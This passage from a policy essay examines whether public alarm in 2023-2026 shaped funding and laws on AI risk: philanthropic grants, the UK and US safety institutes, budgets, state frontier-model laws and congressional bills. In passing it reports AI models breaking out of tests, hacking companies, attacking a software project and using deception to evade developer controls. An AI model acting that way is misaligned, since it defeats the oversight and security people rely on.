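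Money from that source also gives critics a reason to doubt the donors' independence. Coefficient and its main funder, Good Ventures, try to address this concern by giving the Against Malaria Foundation any stakes they acquire in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees.

A shortage of grantmakers may also limit funding, regardless of public attention. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, argued that Coefficient had far more capital than its staff could find projects for, and that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. The post was advertising the job, but if it was even roughly right, another $100 million raised by a surge of public concern would not produce $100 million of good grants until someone hired the staff to make them.

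### A launch on 9 September

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation, while outlets were still publishing first reports such as *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026). It invited founders to start organisations to address catastrophic AI risks and offered them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Coxon's post did not prompt Moskovitz's funding, though a chart would show news coverage and grant announcements rising together that week. Such a programme takes time to design, and Coefficient had a list of the organisations it wanted, funding bands for three stages of growth, and a member of staff who had already led the project. Nor did the programme prompt the post, since it did not exist yet when Coxon wrote.

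A delay of a few weeks would be harder to interpret, because Coefficient can move quickly. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. A grant in late September could have been a response to the coverage, but only the funder's records would show whether it was.

The coverage more plausibly influenced two announcements the following week. On 14 September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years and launched the GTR AI Safety Fund, which covers loss of control among other subjects. On 15 September Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, promised $5 million for safety research. The organisation behind Beckers's fund, which he co-founded in 2023, was already making grants, so the coverage might have affected the date of his announcement more than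 his decision. A company can agree to spend $5 million within a week, especially when the news is about the danger its customers pose to humanity. I would not put much weight on either case, though, because the sums are small and neither donor has publicly explained their reasoning in detail.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) first round of 2023 is weak evidence that news about AI increases funding, even though ChatGPT was famous and the extinction statement came out that year. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that the round distributed $21 million, when SFF had estimated $10 million. But SFF regularly gives more than it expects, as it did in the first round of 2020 and again in 2024. Its giving had also more than tripled before ChatGPT existed, from $5.4 million in 2020 to $19.4 million in 2021.

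The main round, which closed to applications in April 2026, reached $63 million, exceeding the estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn funded $34.1 million of it, compared with $34.3 million of recommendations in 2025. A second donor, Moskovitz, funded the rest, which accounted for almost all of the growth. Tallinn was also giving through other channels, including a conditional $10 million for Lightcone Commons, so his total giving may well have risen.

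### Grants that could embarrass the cause

Public debate affected SFF's grants in 2026 through concern about reputation and the tone of the debate. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund's process, announced that it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. According to Manifund, it also did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI.

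The company took advice on difficult cases. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that nine outside organisations agreed to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Their opinions were not binding, although the company had at first told its evaluators that the panel could veto grants. The company expects to consult the panel more often, and to refuse more grants, if "AI-related chaos" increases.

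These conditions affected which grants were made. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged on 9 September that it had not made some grants that evaluators had recommended. One evaluator complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) about confusing new policies meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. The complaint predates Ashkie's update and refers to September decisions as still to come, so these policies were not a reaction to Coxon either.

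The amount at stake was modest. The average grant in the main round was about $550,000, so if the company had refused all 35 grants that the panel might have reviewed, and they were of average size, the loss would have been about $19 million. That would be a serious loss for campaign groups but only about 1 percent of the money expected for the whole field. The real figure must be lower unless the disputed grants were unusually large, because the company did not refuse every grant the panel reviewed.

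On 3 October SFF went further and withdrew its already published recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Its stated reason was public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", rather than the quality of his research. He kept an earlier, smaller grant that SFF had already paid.

Other funders have similar rules. The Future of Life Institute refuses to fund anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment. This rule is narrower than SFF's, since a peaceful campaign can still inflame a debate. The institute also pays people to change the debate. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant to help storytellers cover AI safety in the mass media. Such grants influence framing, which is another reason a correlation between coverage and grants cannot show that donors follow the news.

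Reputation works differently from the mechanism in the neglect argument, where funders dismiss loss of control as science fiction and fund work on deepfakes instead. SFF takes the risk of extinction seriously, and its call for applications quotes the 2023 statement on extinction. But its conditions discouraged some ways of talking about the danger, which probably matters more to campaigners than to people studying how to control an AI system. Applicants who cannot tell where the line is may also soften their message in advance, which would not show up in a list of refused grants.

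Whether losing some noisy advocacy harms safety depends on how much public campaigning achieves. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working quietly for years. His examples were export controls on chips and the network of government safety institutes. If he is right, the loss does little harm. But he allowed that public argument may be necessary, and many of the quiet workers had been influenced by earlier writing about AI risk. A funder that looks only at the recent work could undervalue the books and essays that persuaded people to do it.

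### What "AI resilience" includes

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, calls its programme "AI resilience", avoiding both "existential risk" and "present harms". The programme covers cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, AI's effects on young people and defences against biological threats. The foundation also considers AI's economic effects part of the wider resilience agenda, though it is developing that work separately.

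A broad label like this can let a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about loss of control support the same programme without accepting each other's view of the future. But it also makes the competition for money harder to see. If the four areas shared the expected $250 million equally, model safety would receive $62.5 million. If the foundation spent most of the money on biology and young people, work on loss of control would receive very little, but the headline figure for AI safety would be the same.

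The foundation's totals also need careful reading. According to Manifund, Inside Philanthropy reported in late September that the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved grant agreements, not payments. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published the recipients.

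The foundation's appointments are a little more informative. It had named a head of bio-resilience by the end of July, but three months later it was still advertising for a programme officer for AI model safety.

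## Government research money and the safety institutes

If public attention affects funding anywhere, it should affect government budgets, because ministers, unlike foundation trustees, have to defend their spending to voters. But a minister who funds AI safety after a month of frightening headlines may have acted on private advice from a few experts, or may have just replaced someone with different priorities. The order of events helps to separate these explanations, and Britain in 2023 is the best place to start.

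### One hundred million pounds, two purposes

Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI in less than eight months.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on AI in a review of foreign and defence policy |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause |
| 13 April | The *Financial Times* publishes Ian Hogarth's essay |
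| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Researchers and executives publish the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government appoints Hogarth to chair the taskforce |
| 2 November | Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce |

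Ministers announced the taskforce before the two public warnings that might seem to have prompted its funding, and they wanted it for a different purpose. The open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Hogarth's essay urged governments to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI", and the £100 million followed 11 days later.

In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers said they would spend the money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Foundation models are large general-purpose systems like the ones behind ChatGPT, and the government wanted Britain to have its own and use them widely. Sunak spoke of growth, better-paid jobs and healthcare. The document mentions safety often, mainly as a way to give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt AI, and does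 not mention extinction or misinformation.

Eight weeks later, the same £100 million had a new purpose. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put "vital AI safety research" first and made it a key focus before the summit. Hogarth said that the field had been under-resourced. On Twitter, he told specialists "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", according to *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The spring's warnings may have changed the purpose of this money, but they did not change the amount.

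The change of purpose is well documented. One likely influence on it was Sunak's meeting with the three company heads on 24 May. The joint statement from the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Only timing links the letter and the essay to Hogarth's appointment. The government explained its choice by citing his annual report on the state of AI, the company he had founded and his investment fund, but not the essay. That omission doesn't show that the essay was unimportant, because a government courting AI companies had an obvious reason not to mention that its new chair wanted to slow them down.

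News coverage could also have influenced Sunak. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) described the taskforce's work alongside the experts' statement on extinction. But a government that took its priorities from the press in general would probably have set up a taskforce on jobs or fraud, because economic harm and deception each appeared in far more articles about AI's harms than existential risk did between 2022 and October 2024. Sunak's taskforce instead worked on the most advanced models, the subject that the experts and company heads were raising with him. Their persuasion of Sunak and his advisers explains that choice better than the volume of coverage does, although a burst of headlines that spring may have made the subject more attractive to him.

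### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both had new governments by 2025, and each renamed its safety institute that year. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025) announced the American change.

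| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" as skills expected of research partners |
| Kept | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse | Foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems |

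The British entries come from the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In it, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. Those assurances seem at odds with an announcement that the institute would leave out bias.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". His claim to be following the public is close to what premise 4 predicts, but he cited no poll or consultation. He also said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government had offered £400,000 for that competition in 2023, enough to fund about two days of the institute's work in 2025.

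The February announcement did not mention loss of control, but Kyle raised it in his letter. Drawing on that year's International AI Safety Report, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Critics of the renaming had other concerns. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the safety institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, on the grounds that AI systems have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security.

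The American change went further. Months before the renaming, the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had sent new research agreements to the institute's outside partners. WIRED reported in March 2025 that the agreements no longer listed safety, responsibility or fairness among the skills that partners should contribute, and asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". They also dropped the development of tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. A university that wanted to keep working with the institute could see from the new terms which subjects to stop mentioning, although NIST had not banned the words from its partners' research.

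According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick then told the renamed body to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" is close in meaning to "not science fiction", but more polite. It lets an official set aside a danger nobody has seen yet without arguing that it is unreal. It also leaves the official open to criticism if someone then demonstrates the danger, as the British institute's own test did in July 2026 when a model attacked a real software project.

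Lutnick gave a different reason for the change as a whole. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the new body as continuing the old one's core mission. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and wanted the institute to survive, so it had a reason to stress continuity. Carvao (2025), at Harvard, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. Each view has some support. The institute stayed inside NIST and went on testing models, but NIST (2025) described its job as being industry's main point of contact in government, an unusual role for a watchdog.

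### What happened to the money

If the new names reflected a loss of interest in safety, budgets should have fallen. The American institute's budget was already small, with Congress setting aside only up to $10 million for it in 2024, so the British figures are more informative. In DSIT (2025), the technology department planned £66 million for the British institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2 percent, the final year's £60 million would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 money, about a sixth less than the 2025/26 budget.

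This slow squeeze on funding shows how low a priority safety was in 2025, though it was hardly an abandonment. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute's £240 million came out of £2 billion for a plan to spread the use of AI, which makes its share 12 percent.

The research also continued, and the part most closely related to loss of control grew. Three weeks after the renaming, the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. Hogarth said in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* that it would support work on "human oversight over autonomous systems" as well as on misuse. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, led by the institute, with more than £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. By 2026 the project's funding had grown to over £27 million.

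That last figure overstates British public spending, because the Alignment Project is a pooled fund. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Even so, Britain had no dedicated public fund for alignment when its institute still had "safety" in its name.

The institute also kept studying persuasion after its focus shifted to security. The experiments in which AI systems beat champion debaters came from the institute and the University of Oxford in 2026. Only bias clearly lost its place. Supporters of the distraction argument could cite that as a case of catastrophic risks pushing out a present harm, and they would be partly right, but the same announcement added fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. Kyle drew the line between crime and national security on one side and fairness and speech on the other.

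### Misinformation loses its grants

If the neglect argument is right, a risk that gets plenty of attention should attract public money. In early 2025, misinformation had as much attention as any AI risk was likely to get. The World Economic Forum had just ranked it the top short-term risk for the second year running.

On 18 April 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, began cancelling grants on misinformation and diversity. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office led by Elon Musk, counted 402 cancelled grants that day and claimed savings of $233 million. It called them all diversity grants, but the NSF's announcement also covered misinformation, so both figures are upper limits for the misinformation grants cancelled that day. More cancellations followed over the next few weeks.

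The NSF cited free speech as its reason. It said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' constitutional rights by promoting a preferred view in public debates. President Trump had signed an order against government censorship on his first day back in office, three months earlier.

Here money moved in the opposite direction from attention, which counts against premise 4 but less against the idea that framing matters. In Entman's terms, Trump's supporters had offered a complete rival frame for misinformation research: the problem was censorship, the culprits were officials and the academics who helped them, and the remedy was to stop funding the research. That frame could affect funding without dominating the news or persuading most of the public, as long as the winning side believed it. Lutnick used the same word,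 "censorship", when he renamed the AI institute six weeks later.

Research on loss of control gained nothing when the government stopped paying for misinformation research. The same government also removed AI safety from its partners' agreements. A change of government explains why both subjects lost support together more easily than competition between them for federal money does.

### A budget after the alarm

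Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the technology department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, near the prime minister, while policy on misinformation went to the department for culture and media. AI security and misinformation then had different ministers and competed only as any two parts of government do.

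Burnham's move came seven weeks before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so it was probably not a response to the warnings of extinction. Its stated purpose was to promote growth and the use of AI in public services, and Sunak's stated purpose in April 2023 had been much the same.

The money came after the September coverage. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported two further items, including a new unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

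| Security item in the October 2026 Budget | £ million |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a new laboratory | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | 70 |
| AI-based national cyber defences | 60 |
| National Agentic Security Unit, for rogue AI systems | 40 |
| Cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils | 24 |
| **Total** | **479** |

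Only the £40 million unit is explicitly about loss of control, and it makes up 8 percent of the total. Adding the institute's whole £120 million would bring the share to a third, but that would overstate it, because the institute also tests for biological and cyber risks. None of the six items is for misinformation.

The Treasury did not say how many years the institute's £120 million would cover. If it spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million a year to £100 million. That is about $134 million, in a year when Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety.

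Ministers did not closely follow public opinion when they divided the package. In polls and message tests from 2025 and 2026, mostly American, jobs repeatedly ranked near the top of people's worries about AI. The chancellor, John Healey, said he shared the concerns of working people, and gave £10 million a year to a programme studying how AI will change work. The new money for security went mostly to biology and computer networks, which worry specialists more than voters. Healey could argue that the government helps workers through much larger budgets for training and benefits.

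Several things could have prompted the funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked it to security incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, which had put governments under pressure. Those incidents preceded Coxon's post. Burnham's government was also new and writing its first Budget, so it might have spent more on AI regardless of press coverage. The Treasury's announcement does not attribute the funding to warnings of extinction, and the package's emphasis on cyber and biological threats suggests that those warnings were not the main reason.

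Burnham noticed the attention, telling a parliamentary committee on 30 November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he explained his worry by citing the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, two of whom he had spoken to that weekend. He did not cite the press. Sunak had met the heads of the same two companies in 2023.

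On this evidence, public funding depended on elections in the United States and on whom prime ministers chose to listen to in Britain. Coverage may have affected the timing and size of the October 2026 package, and it probably made it easier for Sunak and Burnham to talk about losing control of AI without sounding eccentric. But it did not determine which AI risks got money in any of these cases, and it did not protect NSF funding for the risk that received the most coverage.

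The institute's part in Burnham's warning also suggests why a short burst of persuasion can have a long effect. Sunak's taskforce had become a permanent adviser, which outlasted his government, a change of name and the department that paid for it. The institute wrote to Burnham that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Such an adviser has an interest in the danger it describes, and the institute's budget had just grown. But it sent the letter a month after the Budget, so the letter cannot have won the £120 million, though anything the institute told ministers earlier may have helped.

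## Which AI risks become law

A prime minister can change a taskforce's purpose in eight weeks, but passing a law requires a majority, definitions that a court can apply, and usually the signature of a governor or president. Legislators worry about voters and follow the news, so if public attention determines which AI risks governments act on, the laws they pass should reflect it. American states have passed dozens of laws on deepfakes and only a few on catastrophic risks, which at first looks like good evidence for the neglect argument.

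### Twelve days in California

On September 17, 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws against election deepfakes. One prohibited people from knowingly spreading deceptive AI-made content about candidates near an election, and the other required large platforms to remove or label such content. On September 29 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic harms and be able to shut them down. The bill would also have let the state sue those developers.

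Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 listed misinformation and deepfakes among the current risks that other bills had addressed. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's sponsor that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he did not dismiss catastrophe as science fiction. The message is therefore poor evidence that ridicule led to the veto. Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta is a simpler explanation, though a governor would be unlikely to give that reason in writing.

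Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticised SB 1047 from the other side, for its "distinctly alarmist" framing. They cited critics who think such bills steer American policy towards speculative threats and away from immediate ones. California's 2024 session does not fit that pattern well. The legislature debated SB 1047 for months and still passed the deepfake bills, along with more than a dozen others on AI, and Newsom signed them.

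In August 2025, the federal judge John Mendez struck down both of the quickly passed laws in a suit brought by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Mendez found that the rule for platforms conflicted with a federal law that shields them from liability for what users post, and that the rule for individuals violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. A month later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed, and it is in force.

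### Many laws against deepfakes, three on frontier developers

By mid-2025, 47 states had some law on deepfakes, according to the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The totals differ a great deal by type.

| Type of deepfake | State laws in 2025 | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 45 states had made AI-made child sexual abuse material a crime, and most also covered images of adults | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 |
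| Elections | 28 states | None |
| Fraud | A few specific laws, such as Pennsylvania's on digital forgery | None specific to AI; general fraud law applies |

The election count comes from the campaign group Public Citizen and the one for child abuse material from the Enough Abuse Campaign.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators introduced it in June 2024, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Other federal bills on deepfakes have made much less progress. One against deceptive AI content in elections cleared a Senate committee in May 2024 but never reached a full Senate vote. In February 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the Artificial Intelligence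 Scam Prevention Act, which would prohibit using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, as "introduced."

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws that impose duties on developers of the most advanced AI systems, often called frontier models. The two best known are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

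| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Safety testing, shutdown capability, liability | Would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, then 30 percent for repeat violations |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
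| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

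The penalties vary widely. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a fine of $600 million under the European law and $1 million for a single violation in California. A person who publishes a sexual deepfake of an adult in the United States can go to prison for two years.

Deepfake laws are far more numerous than laws on frontier developers, but states began passing them much earlier. Texas and California passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019, and only five states had one at the start of 2024. But three states had laws on frontier developers within nine months of Newsom signing SB 53. New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and the governor had signed it by December, which is less time than the TAKE IT DOWN Act took. Election deepfake laws multiplied only in 2024 and 2025, after good image and voice generators had become cheap, so the arrival of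 the technology explains their timing at least as well as the emergence of concern about deepfakes does.

The state frontier laws also cover deception by AI models, which the neglect argument gives no reason to expect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a June 2026 federal draft and notes that only the state laws count it as a critical safety incident when a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. California's legislators wrote that clause a year before the evening news led with extinction, when existential risk was a small part of AI coverage. However, they made it easy to comply with. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the bills that followed SB 1047 relied more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over that bill.

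### Official words about remote dangers

In October 2016 a White House committee published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The committee reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on the harder ones.

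That argument works only while the two sets of policies are the same. They differ once somebody proposes a rule that makes sense only if the fears are justified, such as requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. Nobody in Washington was proposing such a rule in 2016, so it is difficult to name a law that the report's wording prevented.

Seven years later, in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the European Parliament the one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Bareis and colleagues treat her speech as a sign that such warnings were already shaping policy. The dates only partly support this. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models, but the Parliament's committees voted to add some on 11 May 2023, nearly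 three weeks before the statement appeared. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the change to a scramble to deal with generative AI. The separate tier for systemic risk came out of the final negotiations that December, so the warnings may have influenced it.

The same article argues, less convincingly, that JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped put existential risk at the centre of US policymaking. Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of framing AI as an existential risk. Vance, as vice president, told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

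### Paris, read from 2026

The Paris summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and the first that neither had "safety" in its name nor gave safety equal emphasis, as Seoul had. That July, Brookings described this as a move by policymakers away from existential risk, and judged it "all to the good" for the time being.

Brookings pointed to limited resources and more urgent harms. It also argued that there was plenty of time, because general intelligence, let alone superintelligence, was remote. It said that training ever larger models had run into diminishing returns, and it cited a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. It also saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Brookings still wanted research on misalignment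 to continue, partly because work on today's failures might help with later ones.

This has held up as a description of the summits. CSIS also saw international meetings turn from safety towards investment, sovereignty and adoption. But it pointed out that lawmakers in different places were converging on the same modest rule requiring frontier developers to write and publish safety frameworks. Lawmakers passed one such rule, SB 53, in 2025, even as the summits moved away from safety.

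Brookings's forecast has held up as badly as Bart Selman's doubts from 2015. By December 2026, members of Congress were drafting powers to limit how far AI may automate AI research. Scarce resources and more urgent harms are reasons for delay that do not depend on the forecast, but they are much weaker without it. A government with limited resources can sensibly postpone a remote problem, but the forecast was Brookings's basis for treating this one as remote.

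### The order and the letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. That ability led the American government to change course on AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to the announcement, after months in which officials had dismissed national security concerns about AI and mostly tried to override state safety laws.

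President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House had called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over fears for American competitiveness, and that the final text cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. The full order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost entirely about cybersecurity and mentions neither loss of control nor misinformation. It sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under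 one clause, none of this may be read as creating a mandatory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department went well beyond the government's earlier order. It told Anthropic in a letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains, Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

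Accounts of the motive for the export controls differ. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The decision had apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, rather than a formal test, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, so outsiders could not tell whether it was a safety measure or a grudge. Neither account cites press coverage of extinction as a factor.

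Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government had in effect created a licensing system. He pointed to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, then got approval for a broad launch in July. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best products, so it was unlikely to treat the request as optional. When Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare in October 2026, the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner opposes Trump, but the sequence of events supports his view that this was licensing in practice.

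If he is right, the strongest control any American authority has exercised over AI came from a president who calls fears of extinction a hoax, and it rested on an export law and concerns about computer security. Framing may have helped, because the term "cybersecurity" let officials restrict a dangerous model without using the language of people they mocked. If so, the effect came from the officials' own choice of frame, and there is no sign that they took it from newspapers.

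The vocabulary changed after the September coverage, but not in the way campaigners wanted. On 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" and inaugurating "the era of super intelligence". The White House unveiled an accord with six companies the same day, and the vice president praised working with the industry rather than regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

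### What Congress had written before September

Three bills on frontier models had serious support in Congress by December 2026, but none had become law. The best available way to check whether the September wave produced these bills is to look at their dates.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|
| 4 June | The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft |
| 23 July | The first FRONTIER Act, taken from that draft |
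| 23 July | The AI Kill Switch Act |
| 8 September | *Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic* |
| 14 September | Press report of a Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models |
| 19 November | Outline of the SAFE AI Act |
| 3 December | The MONITOR Act |
| By 4 December | A revised FRONTIER Act |

The idea of a federal regulator for frontier AI was therefore well advanced before Coxon posted anything. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as a bill, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* expresses surprise at the speed. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the bill already provided for suspending a dangerous model's development or deployment.

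The kill switch bill, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them, came out the same day. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked it to that month's break-in by an OpenAI model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covered the Senate draft six days after the resignation, but even that draft probably took longer than six days to negotiate.

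Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The later bills show some effect of the coverage. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, began a post on 13 September by mentioning the week's "news and warnings" about AI. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he also called the technology "science fiction come to life", using the critics' label to argue for urgency. But Schiff represents the state where most of the companies are, and wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years. The coverage seems to have given him an occasion to act on what he already believed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors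 of the SAFE AI Act justified it by citing recent incidents in which models had broken out of tests and hacked other companies, and a "growing chorus" of expert warnings.

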